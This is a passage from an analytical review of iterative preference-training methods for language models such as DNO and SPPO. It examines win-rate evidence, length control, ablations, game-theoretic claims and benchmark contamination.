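Mistral's gain in the third round is less convincing. Its LC win rate against GPT-4o rose by 4.82 points, but both win rates against the older GPT-4 fell slightly, and the average answer grew by more than 2,000 characters. A general improvement should have raised the win rates against both opponents. Tsai and colleagues suggest that training on the gold responses may make the model write more like GPT-4o, and that the judge could score this style differently when GPT-4o is also the opponent. They did not test this, and with only one run, the result could also be noise.

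The averages also include some very long answers. In Llama's last round, the median was 2,796 characters, almost 1,000 below the mean, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, these answers alone would raise the mean by about 600 characters.

Nobody measured how often the Mistral model hit the limit, but its average of 7,506 characters looks suspiciously long. After the second round, it averaged 2,951 characters on the training prompts and 5,365 on AlpacaEval. The prompts differed, and so did the sampling. The model sampled with some randomness during training but almost always chose the most probable next token in the evaluation, which makes small models more prone to repeat themselves, so some of the extra length may be repetition.

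The re-implementation also reproduced an odd result from the original paper. Over the Llama run, GPT-4o's average rating of its own gold responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26, while its rating of the student's responses rose from 3.28 to 4.52. Either harder prompts in the later rounds or stronger competition from the student could explain the fall.

### Gains without longer answers

In a side experiment, Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the best-rated answers in UltraFeedback before applying DNO. This kept the answers short for the first two rounds. They did not compare answers of matched length, but this experiment comes close.

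| Model | Raw against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 35.51 | 62.19 | 2,237 |
| Llama, fine-tuned for three epochs | 35.47 | 63.35 | 2,417 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then two rounds of DNO | 44.22 | 72.42 | 2,285 |
| Mistral, untrained | 5.47 | 18.66 | 1,375 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned for three epochs | 4.98 | 15.69 | 1,804 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned, then two rounds of DNO | 10.68 | 32.92 | 1,768 |

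Fine-tuning alone had achieved almost nothing. After preference training, Llama's raw win rate against GPT-4o was almost nine points higher than before any training, though its answers were only 48 characters longer on average. Mistral's raw win rates more than doubled compared with the fine-tuned model, while its answers became slightly shorter.

The comparison at equal average length is the study's best evidence that DNO does more than lengthen answers, because it needs no statistical correction. However, lengths may still differ on individual prompts. GPT-4o is also still the judge, so the improvement could be in content or in a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

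### An 8B model above a 70B model

The trained Llama 8B model scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters, on all four win rates. It led GPT-4o by 3.92 points with length control and by 8.32 points without. Tsai and colleagues say, with good reason, that this result compares the two models under one test protocol and does not rank them.

The two models were each compared with the same two opponents, not with each other. The judge was the model whose ratings had been used to train the smaller one. The 70B model was not trained on those ratings, and its answers were half as long, at 1,873 characters.

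Before DNO, the 8B model also trailed the 70B model by only 4 to 6 points on three of the four measures and by 9.69 on the other. When a test separates two models so weakly, a specialised round of training can easily reverse their order. SPPO had already lifted Llama 3 8B above Llama 3 70B on the public leaderboard. So had SimPO, another relative of DPO, which gave the 8B model an LC win rate of 44.7% against the 70B model's 34.4%.

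Mistral 7B did not overtake the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o came within a quarter of a point of Mixtral's, but it trailed by 4.65 points with length control and by 12.83 points in raw win rate against the older GPT-4.

### Replacing GPT-4o as the oracle

Tsai and colleagues also tried open models from each student's family as the preference oracle. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the Llama student's answers, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, rated the Mistral student's answers. GPT-4o remained the judge.

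| Student and oracle | LC against GPT-4o | Share of LC gain kept | Raw against GPT-4o | Share of raw gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4o | 45.32 | – | 48.26 | – |
| Llama, Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13 | 62% | 47.45 | 94% |
| Mistral, GPT-4o | 18.44 | – | 18.53 | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 16.30 | 82% | 17.81 | 94% |

Most of the gain therefore does not require ratings from the judge. This makes it less likely that the student merely learned GPT-4o's rating preferences, but it does not rule out preference leakage, because the team did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. If GPT-4o wrote them, the student still learned from the judge's writing.

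The Llama run may have lost five LC points because GPT-4o is a more accurate oracle, or because GPT-4o favours students it has trained. Only a judge from outside the GPT family could distinguish these explanations. The Llama student trained by the 70B model also outscored its teacher on three of the four measures, which is another reason not to treat these win rates as a scale of general ability.

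The Mistral run was erratic. Its LC win rate peaked at 16.40% in the first round, while average answer length fell from 8,264 characters to 5,365 and then rose to 7,699. The second round with GPT-4o as oracle has the same 5,365 figure, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### What the ablations can show

Tsai and colleagues removed parts of DNO one at a time from the Llama run to find out which ones matter. They used a separate training configuration for these tests, so the first row differs from the main result.

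| Version | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 64.21 | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97 | 40.91 | 55.36 | 66.15 | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN rule) | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the gold response won | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 60.51 | 4,802 |
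| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | 41.61 | 50.10 | 67.45 | 2,489 |

Removing any component lowers the LC win rate by 6 to 9 points against GPT-4o and by 9 to 19 against the older GPT-4, but most of the effect disappears in the raw win rate. By that measure, three of the four reduced versions are within a point of full DNO against GPT-4o, and the same three score higher than it against the older GPT-4. The fourth, which is restricted to pairs that the gold response won, scores three to four points lower than full DNO against both models.

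Removing the gold responses lowers the LC win rate against GPT-4o by 6.93 points but the raw win rate by only 0.86. The length correction accounts for the other 6.07 points. It lowers the score of the version without gold responses and raises the score of full DNO, even though full DNO wrote answers twice as long.

The version without earlier pairs started from the fine-tuned model, so its baseline is a different run, one that also started there but kept those pairs. That run scored 44.92% with length control and 45.14% raw against GPT-4o. Dropping the pairs lowered the length-controlled score by 9.92 points and the raw score by 3.53 points. The raw drop is only weak evidence for keeping the pairs, because it is about one and a half standard errors.

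The version without gold responses is also the closest to pure self-play, because the model is trained only on comparisons among its own answers. It still beat the untrained model by 5.26 LC points and 5.40 raw points. The raw gain is most of the 6.26 points that full DNO gained in the same configuration.

### A correction under strain

In this study, length control sometimes raised a model's score when its answers got longer, although it should lower the score of a model that wins by writing more. In the third round of the run that began with fine-tuning, Llama's answers grew from 2,285 to 4,342 characters. Its raw win rate rose by less than a point against GPT-4o and fell by three points against the older GPT-4, but its length-controlled (LC) win rates rose by 6.02 and 13.90 points, respectively.

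A likely reason is that the regression fits its length coefficient to each model's own wins and losses. Suppose a model sometimes rambles to the token limit and loses those comparisons. Its longer answers then lose more often, so the regression estimates that length lowers its chance of winning. Setting the length difference to zero removes this estimated effect and raises the model's score. This would be the reverse of the truncation trick that Dubois and colleagues tried to guard against.

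The LC win rate depends on more than average answer length. Offline DPO, which Tsai and colleagues ran as a baseline, produced answers with an average length within 64 characters of the untrained Llama model's. Against the older GPT-4, its raw win rate was eight points lower than the untrained model's, but its LC win rate was almost 17 points higher. The LC win rate needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it can reverse a comparison between two models whose answers have a similar average length.

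Dubois and colleagues validated their length correction with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. Tsai and colleagues used a different judge and reference, and their models' answers averaged up to 8,264 characters, about four times as long. They were therefore applying the correction well outside the conditions in which it was validated. The correction is imperfect even under more ordinary conditions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the length-controlled (LC) win rate of one Llama-3-8B model ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

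The ablated components may still be useful, since the regression could reflect a real difference in quality that the raw win rate does not show. But the ablations cannot establish which parts of DNO matter without a comparison of answers of similar length.

### Few pairs and no repeated runs

The number of answers sampled per prompt made little difference. The LC win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 43.90% and 45.96% with one, three, five or seven samples, and showed no trend. Five samples yielded 68,524 training pairs, about ten times the 6,733 from one sample, with no measurable benefit.

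The minimum rating margin had just as little effect. Between margins of one and five points, the LC win rate varied from 36.60% to 38.99%, while the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. With those 1,815 pairs, the raw win rate was still 6.42 points above that of the untrained model, about half of the main run's gain. At a batch size of 32, that is fewer than 60 updates, and the learning rate takes 100 updates to reach its full value. Either very little preference training is enough to produce a large gain, or the reported count does not cover the whole run. If the count is right, the gain more plausibly comes from a change in how the model answers than from new abilities.

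The margin experiment also shows roughly how much results vary. It used separate scripts and capped training at 2,000 steps per round. With the standard margin of two, its version of full DNO reached an LC win rate of 37.72%, compared with 43.90% in the other ablations and 45.32% in the main run. The corresponding raw win rates were 42.92%, 41.77% and 48.26%.

Tsai and colleagues rightly warn against comparing results across these configurations. But three versions of nominally the same method differ by 7.6 LC points, as large as the effect most of the ablations seemed to show. In the margin experiment, full DNO scored within the range of the reduced versions in the main ablations (35.00% to 37.98%). Because the team trained each configuration only once, nobody can say how much of this spread is random.

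### Cost and missing checks

A full three-round run made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly one per prompt for the gold response and one for the ratings. The run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. In each round, generating the answers took three to four hours, rating them about two, and training six to eight.

The run behind DNO's headline figure was far more expensive. Rosset and colleagues put the cost of each of its six rounds at about $34,000 for ratings and $6,000 for sampling, or roughly $240,000 in total before training. Tsai and colleagues worked at about a tenth of that scale, so the rise to an LC win rate of 33% with 600,000 prompts has not been independently repeated.

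Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human raters or outside judge and ran no standard benchmarks that could reveal a loss of other abilities. They also say their results would be too optimistic if they chose the learning rate using AlpacaEval itself.

The study lacks two baselines that matter for interpreting its results. The first is the original model trained with ordinary DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates, which would show whether repeated rounds add anything. The study's offline DPO run can't show this because it used older answers and ratings from UltraFeedback. The second is the model fine-tuned directly on GPT-4o's answers. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues, which found that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback arose because the model giving the feedback was stronger than the one that wrote the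 fine-tuning data. The study's own fine-tuning baseline has the same weakness, since it relied on answers from models available in 2023.

The study reproduced the main result of DNO's smaller experiment, that three rounds with a stronger model as teacher considerably raise a small model's win rate when that teacher is the judge. It extended the result to two new base models, and the runs that began with fine-tuning suggest that a good part of the gain does not come from longer answers. It did not test whether the improvement would hold with human judges or an unrelated judge. Its evidence for DNO's individual design choices depends too much on the length correction to show which of them are needed.

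## Did the game-theoretic objective make the difference?

The SPPO and DNO papers attribute their gains to a game in which each round of training moves the model towards a Nash equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that the gains come from repeated training on fresh answers with a good oracle, which iterative DPO also does, without a game. If that is right, a loss function derived from the game should add little once the data, the oracle and the number of rounds are the same.

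### What the theory guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove a result about the mixture of the models from all *T* rounds, which answers by picking one of those models at random. They measure its distance from the equilibrium by

$$
\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T)-\min_{\pi} P(\bar\pi_T \succ \pi)=O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)
$$

where π̄_T is the mixture. If its strongest opponent wins 60% of comparisons, the mixture wins 40% and the gap is 0.2. At the equilibrium both figures are 50% and the gap is zero. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. The SPPO experiments ran for three.

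The mixture matters because the latest model may never settle when preferences are circular. Suppose answer A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C, so the update favours C. Once C is common, B wins most often, and once B is common, A does. The model keeps cycling, and only its average over many small steps approaches one third for each answer, a mixture that no opponent can beat.

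Neither team evaluated the mixture. In Rosset and colleagues' paper, the idealised algorithm returns it, but the practical one returns the single model that did best on validation data, because they consider deploying a mixture unrealistic. They offer a second guarantee for single models: after an exact update, the oracle prefers the new model to the previous one at least half the time. This guarantee does not cover older models. With circular preferences, the second model can beat the first and the third can beat the second, while the third still loses to the first, so the guarantee is least useful in the case that motivates the game. Tsai and colleagues add that the guarantee does not imply rising benchmark scores and does not carry over to the practical procedure.

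SPPO's experiments also departed from the conditions of the theorem. The proof uses a step size η that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, whereas the experiments used η = 1,000. If one answer has a win rate of 0.74 and the others 0.44, the exact rule with this step size multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e³⁰⁰, which would put practically all the probability on that answer in a single round. A second departure was to replace the rescaling term with the constant η/2. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that each pair of answers has a clear winner and that either answer is equally likely to win. Under that assumption, however, every answer wins about half of its comparisons, so the model has nothing to learn.

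AlpacaEval cannot show how close a model is to the equilibrium, because it measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, while the equilibrium is defined by performance against the strongest possible opponent. The comparisons judged by PairRM, SPPO's own oracle, are a closer test. IPO's final model beat SPPO's in them, so SPPO had not reached the equilibrium of the game that PairRM defined. GPT-4 Turbo still preferred SPPO's answers, probably for some reason other than closeness to the equilibrium.

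### DNO trains with the DPO loss

For two answers with win rates r₁ and r₂, the idealised DNO algorithm trains the model to prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). With win rates of 0.9 and 0.4, the target is σ(0.5), about 62%. Training on that pair stops once the model's preference, computed from its log ratios as in DPO, reaches 62%. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no target can exceed σ(1), about 73%.

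The practical version uses the DPO loss, which sets the target to 100% for every pair. No finite gap between winner and loser satisfies that target, so the loss always rewards a wider one. Rosset and colleagues reconcile this version with the theory by multiplying the win rates and η by the same constant. This leaves the ideal update unchanged and moves the target closer to 100%, and the margin filter means the constant need not be very large. However, they used β values of 0.05 or 0.1, which are ordinary for DPO. Tsai and colleagues, who used 0.1, point out that a gap on a six-point rubric is not a calibrated difference in win rates. They suggest testing the argument by varying β at a fixed margin, but did not run that experiment.

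The ratings also remove circular preferences from the game. GPT-4 Turbo gives each of the six candidates a single number, so the training pairs for any one prompt always follow a simple ranking, even if GPT-4 Turbo's preferences might be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO resembles DPO. They call it surprising that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the equilibrium, and stress that their general framework is broader. Wu and colleagues call DNO's practical algorithm essentially the same as iterative DPO. This seems right, so DNO's scores cannot show that an objective derived from a game beats DPO.

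The controls in the DNO paper do show where the gain came from. All of these runs used UltraFeedback and started from the same checkpoint:

| Training | LC win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 after one epoch | 10.76 | – |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.62 | 0.86 |
| One pass over the pairs from all three DNO rounds | 18.58 | 7.82 |
| Offline DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs | 19.49 | 8.73 |
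| DNO, three rounds | 22.59 | 11.83 |

Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset achieved about three quarters of DNO's length-controlled gain. DNO, which trained in repeated rounds on fresh answers, scored 3.10 points higher than this offline DPO run and 4.01 points higher than a single pass through the pairs DNO had collected. These differences are only one and a half to two standard errors. DNO's lead over offline DPO in raw win rate is 6.75 points, which is too large to be chance, although DNO's answers were also longer. Fresh samples probably helped, but all three preference-training runs used the same loss function, so it can't explain the differences between them.

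### SPPO against iterative DPO

SPPO has its own loss function, so it allows a more direct test. The table compares it with two iterative DPO models that share its base model and oracle, one trained by Wu and colleagues and the other by Snorkel.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 7.59 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 | 7.58 |
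| Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO, round 2 (its best) | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 | 7.06 |
| Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 | 7.09 |

SPPO beats the best round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO run by 4.30 points, but it beats Snorkel's DPO model by only 2.14, which is roughly one standard error. The two DPO runs differ by 2.16 points, so about half of SPPO's apparent advantage may come from how well each team tuned DPO. On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues' DPO run scored well below the starting model's 7.51 in every round, while Snorkel's model scored slightly above it, which also suggests that Wu and colleagues' settings did not suit DPO.

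SPPO matched Snorkel's raw win rate with answers about a fifth shorter, which is a practical advantage. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard, 23.3 to 20.7, but that difference is about one standard error.

IPO's results are a problem for the game-theoretic explanation. Wu and colleagues write that iterated IPO and SPPO can both find the equilibrium by design, unlike DPO. Yet in their experiment, IPO's LC win rate never exceeded DPO's in the same round. Seeking an equilibrium is evidently not enough to beat DPO, so SPPO's advantage must depend on something more specific.

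The difference may come from the shape of SPPO's loss. At the start of each round, the model in training equals its reference, so all log ratios are zero. DPO then pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal force, while SPPO pushes each answer in proportion to how far its win rate is from one half. If the two win rates add up to 1, both methods push in the same direction, but SPPO pushes harder on pairs where the oracle strongly prefers one answer. Later in the round, DPO's push weakens as the gap between the answers widens. SPPO's continues until each answer's log ratio approaches its own target, which is very far from zero when η is 1,000.

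This explanation does not depend on game theory. Wu and colleagues, who developed SPPO, show that the method is close to a policy gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning that raises an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In SPPO, the reward is the win rate and the baseline is one half. Wu and colleagues also note that REBEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues based on predicting differences in reward, becomes almost the same algorithm when the rewards are preferences.

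The two-sample variant of SPPO suggests that the game-theoretic objective made little difference. If the objective mattered, a better estimate of each answer's win rate should help, but using five answers instead of two raised the model's length-controlled win rate by only 0.27 points.

### The case for SPPO's objective

The best argument for SPPO is that its LC win rate rose in all three rounds, while DPO's and IPO's peaked earlier.

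SPPO's steady improvement may come from its separate targets for the winner and the loser. If DPO mainly lowers the loser's probability in every round, the model may drift towards answers that are neither the winner nor the loser, whereas SPPO's loss directly raises the winner's probability. This mechanism is plausible and a good reason to use the loss, but it depends on the squared error with two targets, not on the equilibrium. The improvement also stopped after the third round in the nine-round rerun of SPPO.

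Game theory may have been more useful in deciding how to use the reference model. Munos and colleagues proved in 2023 that the latest model can converge without a mixture if the game penalizes both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues describe how to adapt DNO to this game. RSPO adds a penalty of this kind to SPPO and scored about six points higher than the SPPO rerun. This result is encouraging for the theory, but developers using ordinary reward models had long applied the same penalty to prevent over-optimization.

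### SimPO and INPO

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither a game-theoretic objective nor a reference model. It scores each answer by its average log probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. Tsai and colleagues cite an LC win rate of 44.7% for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SPPO's rate on the same base model is 38.77%.

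This comparison is more informative if both methods used the same oracle. The preference pairs for SimPO's model apparently also came from PairRM, which compared answers sampled in a single pass. If so, a method without a game-theoretic objective beat SPPO by about six points with the same oracle and fewer rounds of sampling. The two teams tuned their methods separately, so tuning may still explain some of the difference.

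INPO does have a game-theoretic objective. Tsai and colleagues cite an LC win rate of 42.6% for it, with an open preference model as the oracle. It started from a Llama-3-8B model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, so it probably had to improve more than SimPO or SPPO to reach the same score. The result shows that a game-based method can score in the same range as SimPO, but not which objective is better, because the starting model and oracle were different.

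### Fresh samples and stronger teachers

Two studies that Tsai and colleagues cite looked directly at the effect of fresh samples. Tang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind RSPO, compared online training, in which the model learns from its own current answers, with offline training on a fixed dataset. Online training did better, and neither data quality nor coverage of possible answers alone could explain the difference. They concluded that sampling from the current model was the deciding factor. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tested semi-online training, in which the model that writes the answers is updated only every few training steps. It matched fully online training and clearly beat offline training.

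SPPO and DNO are also semi-online, but they refresh their samples far less often. With about 20,000 pairs per round and a batch size of 64, SPPO makes over 300 updates before it samples again. DNO's first round on UltraFeedback had about 60,800 new pairs, enough for 950 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues' result is good evidence that some delay does no harm, but it may not apply to delays this long. More frequent sampling might improve both methods without any change to the loss.

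For DNO, the benefit might also come from access to GPT-4 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than the AI-feedback pipelines they examined. But in Rosset and colleagues' DNO experiments, fine-tuning Orca-2.5 for four epochs on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts gained less than one LC point, compared with almost nine from offline DPO.

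However, their fine-tuning baseline may have been weak. It used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in most of their preference experiments, and two further epochs on Orca-2.5's original data had raised the LC win rate by more than five points. On this evidence, the model learned more from comparing good and bad answers than from the good answers alone, but settling the question would take a stronger baseline.

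### Tuned comparisons of many losses

Most of these comparisons rest on one run per method, but *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO using five random seeds for each. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
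| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | 4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | 3.85 | 0.0189 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | 2.84 | 0.0521 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | 2.59 | 0.0614 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |

SPPO had the third-highest average, but its lead over DPO is not statistically significant. Among 19 alternatives tested against DPO, a few will look better by luck, so the study required a p-value below 0.0026. None of the four in the table is close to that threshold. But with five seeds, only a very large difference could have met it, so the result is compatible with a real advantage of two or three points.

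ORPO, which led the table, is not a game-based method. It combines fine-tuning and preference training in one step and needs no reference model. The choice of seed alone gave DPO's accuracy a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If AlpacaEval scores vary as much between training runs, SPPO's 2.14-point lead over Snorkel's model could easily disappear in a repeat.

The study classes SPPO's training as pathological because its loss rose to 84. That number is hard to compare with DPO's loss because SPPO's is a squared error whose size depends on η. The trained models also still did well. A bigger limitation is that results from school mathematics on a small model are weak evidence about conversation on a model five times the size, especially since the study found that the ranking of algorithms changes with model size.

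Other recent work suggests that the choice of loss matters less than the papers proposing new ones imply. In a preliminary check on two review-writing tasks, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO and three other variants did not consistently beat DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed, varied the data, and found that a small mixture of carefully selected pairs outperformed larger datasets on a range of tests. Neither study included SPPO or DNO, so their results are only indirect evidence about those two methods.

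### Circular preferences

If the game has a distinctive benefit, it should appear when preferences are circular. When an oracle gives every answer a single score, the highest-scoring answer beats or ties with every other, so the equilibrium is to give that answer, just as in ordinary reward maximisation.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built an oracle without this restriction. Two of the team, Yue Wu and Quanquan Gu, had also worked on SPPO. Their model represents each answer as a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vectors lie in a plane, and for vectors of length 1 at angles *a* and *b*, the first answer beats the second with probability

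$$
P=\sigma\big(\sin(b-a)\big)
$$

Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a perfect circle, in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues constructed four sets of circular preferences from UltraFeedback. In one, the most honest answer beats the most truthful, the most truthful beats the most helpful, and the most helpful beats the most honest. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four sets, while a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No single ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a circle right, so three of the Bradley-Terry model's four results were close to the best it could do, although Zhang and colleagues liken it to random guessing.

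These tests concern the oracle, not the language model that learns from it. Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of oracle to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three rounds of SPPO, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Oracle | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 |
| General preference model, 2 billion parameters | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 |
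| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| General preference model, 8 billion parameters | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rate, which was higher with the general preference model at both sizes. But that model also led to longer answers, and with length control its win rate was three to four points lower than the other oracle's. It had been the more accurate oracle on RewardBench, a test of preference models, so worse overall judgment does not explain the lower win rate. Each row is a single run and the differences are less than two standard errors, but there is no sign that SPPO needs an oracle that can represent circular preferences.

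With the same starting model and loss, the choice of oracle changed SPPO's LC win rate by up to 6.49 points. That is more than SPPO's lead over either iterative DPO model at its best.

These results do not test the original motivation for the game. AlpacaEval's prompts may contain few circular preferences, so a method that handles them well would gain little there. A proper test would train a language model with an oracle known to be circular and check whether the model learns to vary its answers as the equilibrium requires, instead of settling on one that another answer beats. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and neither did Wu, Rosset, Zhang and their colleagues.

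## Did reasoning and knowledge improve as well?

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, not how often they are correct. The SPIN, SPPO and DNO papers also report scores on the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests have fixed correct answers and need no judge. The average score rose in all three papers, but results differed widely between tests. Scores for avoiding common falsehoods rose considerably, knowledge scores hardly moved, and arithmetic scores rose in some runs and fell sharply in others.

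### Six tests and one average

| Test | Task | Worked examples shown first |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 25 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a short description | 10 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | 5 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from 57 subjects | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | Favour true answers over popular falsehoods | 0 |
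| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 5 |

MMLU is the main test of knowledge and GSM8K the main test of arithmetic reasoning. GSM8K is also the only one of the six tests in which the model writes out a solution, and the software checks the final number. In the other five, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers.

TruthfulQA contributed a lot to the gains. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes it as 817 questions in 38 categories, written to target things that some people get wrong. One question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The answer that comes to mind, Vatican City, is too small.

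The leaderboard scores TruthfulQA with a measure called MC2, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines as the normalized total probability of the true answers:

$$
\mathrm{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in\text{true}}p(a)}{\sum_{a\in\text{true}}p(a)+\sum_{a\in\text{false}}p(a)}
$$

A higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a model knows more. Suppose a model gives the true answers to a question a total probability of 0.004 and the false ones 0.006. Its score is the true answers' share of the combined probability, or 0.4. If training halves the probability of the false answers and leaves the true ones alone, the score rises to 0.57, although the model has learned no new fact. The TruthfulQA paper also found that larger models tended to do worse, because they are better at imitating what people write.

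### Where the gains came from

The table shows how much each score changed between the starting model and the last round, in percentage points.

| Method and starting model | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.90 | +2.13 | +1.02 | +0.01 | +6.39 | −0.98 | +1.92 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +1.71 | +0.27 | −1.18 | −0.70 | +3.12 | +0.75 | +0.66 |
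| Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO, same Mistral | +1.54 | +0.60 | −0.71 | −0.15 | +1.04 | −9.63 | −1.22 |
| Wu and colleagues' IPO, same Mistral | −0.68 | −1.20 | −0.47 | +0.42 | +0.27 | −4.48 | −1.02 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO, same Mistral | +2.39 | +0.75 | −0.24 | +1.68 | +4.01 | −5.16 | +0.57 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 after one epoch | +6.3 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +11.7 | −9.3 | +2.3 |
| Rosset and colleagues' SPIN version, same Orca-2.5 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +11.2 | −18.7 | +0.8 |
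| Original SPIN, zephyr-7b-sft-full | +5.46 | +2.69 | −0.47 | −0.93 | +11.17 | +12.21 | +5.02 |

SPPO raised the Llama model's average on six tests from 68.37 to 70.29. More than half of the total gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 51.65 to 58.04. MMLU barely changed, from 65.59 to 65.60, and GSM8K fell from 75.89 to 74.91. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so a one-point change is within sampling error. The average gain on the other five tests was about one point, mostly from ARC and HellaSwag.

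On Mistral, TruthfulQA accounts for almost four fifths of SPPO's small net gain. The average of the other five tests rose by only 0.17 points. MMLU fell from 59.15 to 58.45, and GSM8K rose from 41.93 to 42.68. SPPO seems not to have seriously harmed either model, but it did little to improve their scores on these tests, apart from TruthfulQA.

Wu and colleagues highlight a leaderboard average of 66.75 for the Mistral model, but that score is from the second round. The model with the headline win rate is from the third round and averaged 66.40, only 0.09 points above Snorkel's DPO model and slightly below the first round of their own IPO run (66.52). The claim that SPPO beats DPO and IPO on the leaderboard therefore depends on which rounds one compares. SPPO scored almost six points higher than Snorkel's model on GSM8K but lower on the other five tests, so their averages are nearly equal.

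DNO had the largest trade-off of the three headline methods. Its average rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, but its GSM8K score fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, far more than chance could explain. An 11.7-point gain on TruthfulQA more than offset that loss. DNO's average was only 1.3 points higher than that of the finished three-epoch Orca-2.5, which had no preference training. Without TruthfulQA, DNO's average was 0.4 points lower than Orca-2.5's.

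The original SPIN paper is the exception. It reports a gain of 12.21 points on GSM8K. GSM8K and TruthfulQA together accounted for more than three quarters of the gain summed across benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and WinoGrande fell slightly, so even SPIN did not improve knowledge as MMLU measures it.

The SPIN paper also reports results on three BIG-Bench reasoning tasks and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. After three rounds of training, accuracy rose from 56.15% to 59.36% on causal judgment, from 49.6% to 51.2% on spotting formal fallacies, and from 45.4% to 47.6% on OpenBookQA, but fell from 96.0% to 94.4% on judging statements about sport. The tests are small, and the BIG-Bench changes amount to about six more correct answers on causal judgment, four more on formal fallacies and four fewer on sport, so they neither support nor contradict a general gain in reasoning.

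### Why did TruthfulQA rise?

Some of the gain may come from training on the test's own questions. SPPO and DNO took their prompts from UltraFeedback, and Tsai and colleagues list TruthfulQA among that collection's sources. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that its developers searched for overlap with AlpacaEval and two other sets and removed 48 prompts. They did not check other tests thoroughly, and they advised users to remove any overlap with the tests they use. Unless the SPPO and DNO teams did that, their models trained on questions from TruthfulQA. The overlap would affect DNO more, because GPT-4 Turbo also supplied an answer to every prompt.

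But contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, after preference training on different parts of UltraFeedback:

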